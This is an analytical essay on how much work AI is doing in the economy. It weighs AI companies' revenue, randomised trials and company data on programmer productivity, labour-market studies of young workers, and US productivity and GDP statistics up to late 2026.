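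| Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | $84 | $16 |
| Hard tasks in high-value professions | $88 | $12 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now earn about 65 cents for every $100 of Erdil's remote-work wage bill. Slow adoption, along with low prices and scarce chips, can explain why they don't earn the amounts in the right-hand column, while missing abilities explain the middle column.

Slow adoption could therefore explain most of the shortfall for well-specified documents, and probably for software that AI can test. For multimedia projects and difficult professional work, the shortfall is mostly due to abilities AI lacks. Those missing abilities also explain why nobody can hand whole jobs to AI yet, since most jobs include some work from the middle column. The $74 for documents is also too high, because someone has to collect the information beforehand and check the result.

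OpenAI's use of AI gives another estimate of how much slow adoption could matter. The median person in its research organisation uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each use more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over a year of 250 working days. If each person costs OpenAI $1 million a year, which is a guess, that minimum is about 24% of their cost.

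If all remote workers used AI that heavily in proportion to their pay, AI developers would earn about $4.7 trillion a year, or 36 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. Erdil's wage bill is about 150 times their revenue, so slow adoption could explain up to a factor of 36 of that gap, leaving a factor of about four. The $4.7 trillion figure is probably much too high, because AI research involves an unusual amount of programming and OpenAI's staff don't pay for the AI they use. Even so, AI revenue could plausibly reach trillions of dollars a year while people still set priorities and correct mistakes, as they do at OpenAI.

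## What studies of firms and workers have found

Test scores and AI companies' own figures are a poor guide to what happens when ordinary firms give AI to their staff. Researchers have measured the effects directly on single programming tasks, whole software products, and the jobs and pay of millions of workers. AI has greatly increased how much code programmers write, but it has raised the number of finished products much less and has had little visible effect on most people's employment.

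### Single programming tasks

In early 2025, AI made a group of experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random whether AI could be used for each task.

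In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial was small, so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to help with. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had found that 96 Google engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, again with a wide margin of error. Both results are now mostly out of date. Becker's developers, for example, mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced several times.

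The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because many figures for AI's uplift come from asking people. In its May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported has the same weakness.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, according to METR (2026). Both margins of error include zero.

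METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

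Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, so it saves 26% of the time overall. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

Timing the work has become harder too. A developer who sets an AI agent going may work on something else until it finishes, and it isn't clear how many hours to count. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. As AI improves, the developers who gain most from it will be the least willing to work without it, so trials of this kind will understate AI's effect more as that effect grows.

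### Output at one software company

A company's own records avoid this problem because they include the tasks that developers would have kept out of a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before the company adds it to its software.

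The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept rising with use.

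The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with colleagues who hadn't started yet, give gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect, because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. A gain between 15% and 50% seems plausible to me.

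The gain in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise a count their boss was watching, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured whether the additional code was useful to the company's customers.

The additional code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The company increasingly let AI do the reviewing, and the share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%. People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, though they often approved them without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, but that measure wouldn't capture code that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

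He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for industry, because this company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Even here, the gain was only about 12%, and not statistically significant, in code repositories from before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. Firms with a lot of old software may therefore gain much less.

The slow build-up of the gains supports the view that adoption takes time. Even with the tools and their employer's encouragement, developers took about nine months of use to nearly double their output. But the models also improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. When they tested for a made-up model release in August 2025, they found as large a jump as for the real ones.

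The company's average spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7x. Some of the increase was spending that moved over from Cursor, a rival tool that the company dropped. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution in treating revenue growth as growth in the work AI does.

The company also paid little for the AI compared with what it may have gained. If a developer costs $10,000 a month and the extra pull requests are as valuable as the old ones, a 46% gain is worth $4,600 a month, more than five times the price of the AI. Measured at customer prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses about 15 times as much AI as this company's average developer did. AI revenue from programmers could therefore keep growing for some time even if AI gained no new abilities.

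### From code to finished software

AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of products, which are what companies sell. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, and matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

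This table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

| What developers produced | Output with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
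| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gains shrink because writing code is only one stage of making software. Say a new feature takes a developer eight hours to write, and people spend another 32 hours agreeing what it should do, reviewing it, fixing problems and preparing the release. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from 40 hours to 33, so the team completes only about 1.2 times as many features even though the developer writes code eight times as fast. This is the weak-link pattern within a single product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

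The way output is counted may explain some of the shrinkage. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, so the 17.3x at the top of the table probably exaggerates the gain. A release may also contain more new features than it used to, in which case the 1.3x at the bottom understates the gain.

The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as a project was starting to grow quickly. Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same comparison for coding tools without AI. Their data come mostly from public projects and leave out software companies write for themselves, where much of the spending on AI coding probably goes.

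They also found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

Total app use may be flat because the new apps are poor or because people need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. Use might also stay flat even if AI could build an excellent app without help, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. The flat figures are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, and better evidence that a large increase in one kind of output can leave consumers doing much the same as before.

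The modest rise in releases is more direct evidence about full automation. If AI could plan, review and release software in addition to writing the code, the gain wouldn't shrink so much between writing and release. By this measure, people were still doing essential parts of software development in early 2026, even though it is the occupation where AI is most advanced.

### Adoption across whole firms

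Few firms used AI when chatbots were new. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses put the share at 3.7% in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Adoption has grown a great deal since then, but the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work it does, because a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised every department.

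Denmark has unusually detailed figures on how heavily people use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, software development, office clerical work and teaching. Most employers in these occupations had taken some step to introduce chatbots.

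| Support from the employer | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Workers who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 40% | about 7% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

In the workplaces with full support, 19% of workers said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Employers' efforts seem to make a large difference, as people who blame slow adoption would expect, although employers who are keen on chatbots may also have keener staff. But even in these workplaces, nearly three quarters of workers didn't use a chatbot every day, though their jobs were well suited to it. The chatbots of 2024 probably weren't much help with most of these workers' tasks.

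Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives at many firms also reported using generative AI but seeing little effect on employment or productivity. An executive's impression of a whole firm is unlikely to be precise, given that programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points. The answers about employment are more reliable, because it is harder to be wrong about whether the firm has cut a large part of its staff.

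### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they had become much more productive.

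Part of the explanation is that 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, so they worked the same hours as before. Some took on new tasks that chatbots had created, such as checking AI's output. A small group of users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

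Firms that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or dismiss people differently from firms that didn't. Young Danes in occupations where AI can help with many of the tasks lost ground, but they did so equally at firms with and without AI, which makes it harder to attribute the loss to the firms' own use of chatbots.

This kind of comparison can miss harm that affects both groups. If a publisher starts using a chatbot instead of a translation agency, the agency's translators lose work whether or not the agency has adopted AI. The larger weakness is that the records end before coding agents became widely useful, so they describe a period when AI mostly answered questions and drafted text.

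### Young workers in exposed occupations

American payroll data are much more recent and less comforting. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, and two Stanford University colleagues track records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026.

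They sort occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in exposed jobs would have been at 110% of its old level if it had kept pace, and it was actually at 89%:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

That is the source of the 19% gap in the paper's headline. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Departures didn't increase, so the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Base pay hardly changed.

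Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, rose by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young workers held less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and about 57% of them were in the most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers, it had removed roughly 1% of all jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed groups. They are cautious partly because exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap from 18% to 9%. But that adjustment may also remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is particularly good at the knowledge that colleges teach.

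Exposed occupations did relatively well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. By November 2022, their relative position had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since fallen about 17 points below that level, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

Probably the strongest reason for caution about the payroll data is that national data show a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed groups. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2% in the payroll data but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. The national figures stop in 2024, so they can't be used to check the widening since then.

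The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in youth employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Youth employment fell in occupations where people hand tasks over and showed no similar fall where they work with Claude. A general slump in hiring graduates or programmers wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

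### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs that AI can help with are largely those that people can do from home, and remote work spread shortly before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have confused the effects of AI with those of remote work. New employees learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, and managers find beginners harder to supervise at a distance. A firm with many remote workers might therefore prefer to hire people who already know the job.

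One study covered 243 million new hires, drawn from people's CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. This compares occupations two standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between a carpenter and a financial analyst. In a calculation that included both factors, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

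The study also found that firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms did. This is better evidence than a rating of which jobs people could do from home.

The timing supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that their figures show junior hiring starting to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The Harvard economist David Deming makes the same point in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). So few firms used AI even in September 2023 that it can hardly explain the start of the decline.

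Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap in their payroll data remains after they adjust for remote work. With Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the estimate falls only from 18% to 15%. Young workers have also lost ground in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls to classify workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler use CVs to classify them by the seniority of their jobs.

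Several other analyses find little sign that AI is affecting the job market for young people. According to OPB, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among recent graduates, and also pointed to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America notes that graduates' advantage in employment had been shrinking since the 2010s.

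The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is reasonable evidence against AI being the main cause of a weak job market. It is weaker evidence against the payroll findings, because the gap they show also appears among jobs that don't require a degree.

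Remote work probably accounts for a good part of the early decline. It is less likely to explain the further widening between July 2025 and June 2026, when working from home was no longer new and AI agents were improving quickly. Forked Lightning suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work split office jobs into digital tasks that AI could then take over. Either way, researchers will struggle to separate them, because the jobs at stake in full automation are by definition the ones people can do from a computer.

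Lambert and Schindler say their results cover only how firms chose between junior and senior staff up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on employment as a whole.

### Helping a worker and replacing one

Most of this research measures how much AI helps a person, which is only loosely related to whether AI could do the work alone. In METR's trials, a human developer does every task, with or without AI. Similarly, a car that steers itself on motorways but needs an attentive driver saves no driver's wages. A careful study of such cars would find almost no effect on employment, but that finding would be very little evidence about when cars will stop needing drivers.

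Large gains aren't a reliable sign that full automation is near either. Spreadsheets made accountants far faster at arithmetic but didn't come close to doing their whole job. An uplift of 1.46x at a software company is consistent both with developers getting faster for decades and with the company needing no developers by 2029.

Employment data are more informative because they would show replacement directly. If AI could already do entire remote jobs cheaply, firms that knew this would be replacing experienced staff as well as hiring fewer beginners. But employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI was growing as late as June 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that full automation is already possible and firms have just not noticed. Like Anthropic's own hiring, it is weaker evidence about the next few years.

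The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, and their paper appeared 15 months later. The best AI system's success rate on the freelance projects later rose about sixfold in nine months. A finding of no effect from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the systems firms use now. Researchers can publish payroll data within about two months, so those data deserve more weight than the uncertainty about causes might suggest.

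## What national statistics show

Gains at individual firms should eventually raise national productivity growth. The size of the increase depends on how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there. A gain that is large for one software company can still be too small to detect in national figures.

### How large an effect to expect

Economists usually estimate the national gain with Hulten's rule, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

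gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

If restaurants make up 4% of GDP and a new oven cuts their costs by 10%, total factor productivity rises by about 0.4%, no matter how advanced the oven is.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the rule to AI. In the abstract of his 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates a gain of no more than 0.71% over ten years. He starts from estimates that AI can help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. On the affected tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour, and labour is about 57% of the cost, so costs on those tasks fall by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year.

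Acemoglu thinks even this figure may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many tasks it has yet to take on depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

Acemoglu's critics think his estimate is much too low, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect far larger effects. The critics reject several of his assumptions. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which a firm often has to set up separately for each use, whereas a chatbot can switch between tasks with almost no extra setup. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots. The calculation also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and any help that AI gives to scientific research. Acemoglu doesn't expect AI to transform research within ten years, and this is probably his biggest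 disagreement with his critics.

The next table repeats the calculation with larger inputs, one of which, the 60%, is a guess. The 46%, which Erdil also used, is the share of US wages in jobs that people could do from home. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI, so they needed about 32% less labour for the same output.

| | Acemoglu | Larger inputs |
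|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can help with | 20% | 46% |
| Part of that work where AI pays for itself | 23% | 60% |
| Labour saved on it | 27% | 32% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Gain per year | 0.07% | 0.5% |

A gain of 0.07% a year would be impossible to see in national data. Even a gain of 0.5% a year, which would matter a lot for living standards, would take statisticians several years to detect with confidence.

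If AI did all remote work at negligible cost, the same rule would give a gain of 46% × 57%, or about 26% of GDP. The rule is unreliable for changes that large, because weak links limit total output, as *AI Economics* (2026) also notes. Still, a gain anywhere near 26% would be obvious within a few years, even in rough data.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But one quarter is a poor guide. Productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and the BLS often revises its quarterly figures by half a point or more.

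| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate found |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | – | 3.6% |

Quartz (2026) reported in June that the BLS had cut its first-quarter productivity figure because the economy had grown more slowly than first thought. In August, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure by half a point. Someone could therefore have used the same quarter to argue that AI was or wasn't working, depending on which month's estimate they cited.

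Annual figures are steadier. In November the BLS raised its estimates of labour productivity growth to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Growth was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it has slowed since 2024. Over almost the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose about twentyfold. Other things affect productivity too, but this pattern would be unlikely if AI were the main driver of productivity growth.

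Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.1% since 1947.

Total factor productivity, which should be a better guide to AI's usefulness, has grown slowly. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that it grew 0.8% in 2025 in private businesses outside farming. Output rose 2.6%, while the combined inputs of capital and labour rose 1.7%. Its growth has slowed in each of the last two years.

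The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes a quarterly measure of total factor productivity that also adjusts for how hard firms are using their staff and machines. For example, a restaurant produces more per hour on a busy night without any improvement in its methods. Over the four quarters to June 2026, total factor productivity rose by 1.1% before this adjustment and fell by 0.4% after it, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The adjustment is an estimate, and these figures are from August, before the BLS raised second-quarter productivity growth, so they may well be revised up in the next update.

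### Whether the J-curve is turning up

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's benefits have begun to appear. In a *Financial Times* article in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He argued that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the phase in which they benefit from that investment.

Brynjolfsson's argument relied partly on the fact that the economy had kept growing while employers had added far fewer jobs than statisticians first reported. BLS (2026) confirmed part of this in March, when it lowered its estimates of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But its latest estimate of 2025 productivity growth, 2.3%, is below the one Brynjolfsson gave.

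The best support for his view comes from the 1990s. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that from about mid-1996, labour productivity grew faster than total factor productivity, much as it has recently. Firms were buying computers, and the wider gains in efficiency became clear only later. The bank uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. Using only the data up to 1997, the model couldn't detect the boom that we now know had begun.

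With data up to the end of 2025, the same model gives a 57% chance that the United States is in a period of high growth based on labour productivity, and a 21% chance based on total factor productivity. Fortune (2026) describes the two measures as pointing in "complete opposite directions", which is an exaggeration, since both probabilities have risen. But 57% is only slightly better than even odds, and the model isn't designed to identify what caused the growth. The comparison with the 1990s is also biased by hindsight, because we remember the investment boom that paid off.

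Several explanations have little to do with AI as a tool. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, breaks down the growth in business labour productivity between early 2023 and mid-2026.

| Annual growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. More investment and heavier use of staff and machines contributed 1.3 points a year to growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argues that workers who produce more because they have more equipment haven't become more efficient in the sense that total factor productivity measures.

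Investment, heavier use and total factor productivity together account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points. Under Li's method, the remaining half point comes from changes in who is working. Suppose a firm has eight engineers who each produce $200,000 a year and two trainees who each produce $50,000. If the trainees leave, average output per worker rises by 18%, though nobody is producing more. Changes in immigration can have a similar effect on national figures. AI might have caused some of this half point if it is why firms have hired fewer young people.

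The starting date also makes recent productivity growth look stronger. Firms hired heavily in 2022, and output per hour fell. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) interprets the growth since then as a recovery from that slump and describes it as steady but unspectacular.

Li also checked whether the growth was coming from the industries that use AI most, which are professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to the rise in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 than it had between 2006 and 2019. This is fairly good evidence against AI as the main cause of the pick-up, although output in service industries is hard to measure because quality matters so much.

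So far the data fit the investment explanation better than Brynjolfsson's, but they don't refute his, because measured productivity also stalls at the bottom of a J-curve. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that AI's effect on productivity is still uncertain.

The share of output that goes to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This might be another sign of automation, because replacing employees with software would move income from wages to profits. But profits can also rise because firms raise prices faster than wages, which seems likely at a time of high inflation.

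### AI as spending

Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody benefits from the AI that runs in them. Statisticians count the construction as investment, as they would for an office block that stayed empty.

This spending is very large. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026)). The economist Dean Baker attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI (*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026)).

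But the United States imports much of the equipment, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so an imported chip adds nothing to GDP on net. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) noted that, for this reason, AI's net contribution was more modest than the investment figures suggested.

The second official estimate raised both AI investment and the related imports. In that estimate, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The calculation is rough because it includes some computers and software unrelated to AI and leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is domestic.

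GDP calculations subtract imported AI chips as imports but also add them as investment. Some commentators count only the subtraction and wrongly conclude that AI is holding growth back. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. It puts that growth at 4.3%, which doesn't match the first official estimate, so its figures may not be comparable.

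AI spending could also reduce growth by taking workers and materials from other projects. Baker reports that construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that some firms can't find builders. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. But he thinks rising share prices, due in large part to AI, have encouraged people to spend more. Nobody can be very sure what growth would have been without the AI boom.

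Spending also adds to growth only if it keeps rising. If companies build $400 billion worth of data centres this year and the same next year, the second year's building adds nothing to growth, even though the country ends up with twice as many new data centres.

Investment figures are weak evidence about how far off full automation is, because they reflect what companies expect from AI. Total factor productivity is a cleaner measure of AI's effect as a tool.

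### What the accounts miss

Total factor productivity could still understate AI's benefits, because the accounts leave some of them out or record them late.

The most familiar omission from GDP is the benefit people get from free chatbots. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying for it. If 150 million Americans each get $20 of benefit a month from free chatbots, the total is $36 billion a year, or about 0.1% of US GDP. That benefit built up over more than three years, so leaving it out lowers measured annual growth by less than 0.05 percentage points. The error would still be small if people valued chatbots at several times that amount.

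Changes in quality are harder to measure. If an AI subscription costs $20 both this year and next, but next year's model is much better, statisticians should count this as a fall in price and a rise in output. They may not notice the improvement, or may not know how to value it. This matters less for AI that businesses buy. If statisticians underestimate how much AI a law firm received, they underestimate the developer's output and the law firm's inputs by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in GDP.

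These errors don't cancel when the law firm's own work gets better. If AI helps it write clearer contracts at the same price, its clients benefit but the accounts show no change. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this unmeasured benefit is. People also complain about careless AI-written work, so the accounts could be either understating or overstating output.

Firms' unmeasured spending on reorganisation is probably the largest error in these statistics. In the earlier J-curve example, $4 of hidden investment for each measured dollar made official productivity growth 0.4 percentage points too low. The $4 figure may be too high for today's boom, because much of the money is going into data centres, and their customers, rather than their owners, have to reorganise.

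### The falling weight of whatever becomes cheap

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each thing. When something becomes very cheap, people usually spend less on it in total, even if they buy more of it. It then has less weight in the average, so further improvements have little effect on measured growth.

Suppose people spend 30% of their money on cognitive services, such as legal advice and software, and 70% on everything else. AI makes these services 100 times cheaper, and people buy ten times as much of them and the same amount of everything else. Their spending on cognitive services falls by 90%, to about 4% of their new total spending.

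How much has the economy grown? The answer depends on which prices we use:

| Prices used to value output | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|
| Prices before the change | 270% |
| Prices updated continually during a gradual change | 37% |
| Prices after the change | 4% |

At the old prices, ten times as many cognitive services are worth 300 instead of 30, and total output rises from 100 to 370. At the new prices, the original quantity of cognitive services is worth 0.3 and the tenfold quantity is worth 3, so output rises from 70.3 to 73. Official statisticians update their prices every year, so they would measure growth of close to 37% if the change took many years.

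The 37% is a reasonable estimate of how much better off people are, because people who get ten times as much legal advice need the extra advice less than they needed the original amount. But it is a poor measure of the technical change. A historian who saw only the GDP figures would not guess that machines had taken over nearly a third of the economy and cut costs there by 99%. This is a further reason, besides Kokotajlo's, not to rely on GDP as a warning.

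The shrinking weight of cheap cognitive services doesn't explain why today's growth figures look ordinary. Even a 37% gain spread over ten years would add more than 3 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the recent rate. These services also lose weight only after their prices fall and people spend less on them. The first large price cuts would come while they still made up 30% of the economy, so the effect on measured growth would be large. US employers still spend enormous sums on cognitive work, so the fall in spending has barely started.

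### How large AI's contribution could be

Li's figures show total factor productivity growing by 0.7% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, 0.2 percentage points faster than between 2005 and 2022. If everything other than AI improved as fast as it did in the earlier period, AI as a tool contributed at most about 0.2 points a year.

A much more generous estimate would assume that all other progress stopped, so that AI accounts for the whole 0.7 points. Adding 0.4 points for hidden investment and 0.1 for free use and unmeasured quality gives 1.2 points a year, or about 4% over the three and a quarter years, compared with about 0.65% on the first set of assumptions. AI's contribution could exceed 4% if productivity in the rest of the economy fell, but that would be an odd coincidence.

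Hulten's rule turns this into an estimate of how much work AI has taken over. Saving all the labour in jobs that people could do from home would be worth about 26% of GDP. A gain of 4% therefore means AI has saved at most about 15% of that labour, and a gain of 0.65% means about 2.5%. AI could have saved more if employees kept the spare time for themselves, because that time wouldn't have raised output.

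Someone who thinks firms are slow to adopt AI can accept the 2.5% limit on what it is doing now and still believe that it could do far more. But the statistics rule out that AI is already doing half of all remote work, because the gain would then be about 13% of GDP.

Missing abilities, slow adoption and weak links would each explain a modest effect so far. The data are consistent with both Acemoglu's 0.07% a year and the 0.5% from the larger inputs. National statistics to late 2026 therefore don't distinguish between these explanations, and low productivity growth is only weak evidence that full automation is far off.

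The argument from fast revenue growth comes closest to the limit. Developers at the software company that He and colleagues studied may have gained about four times what their employer paid for AI, after subtracting the price. If every customer gained that much and half the sales were in the United States, the $100 billion rise in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in the first ten months of 2026 would have added about 0.7% to US output, which is large but within the limit. Most customers probably gain less, since that company was unusually keen on AI. If the two companies' revenue triples again over the following year and customers keep gaining as much from what they spend, the addition would be nearly 2%. That would more than double recent growth in total factor productivity and would almost certainly show up in the statistics before long.

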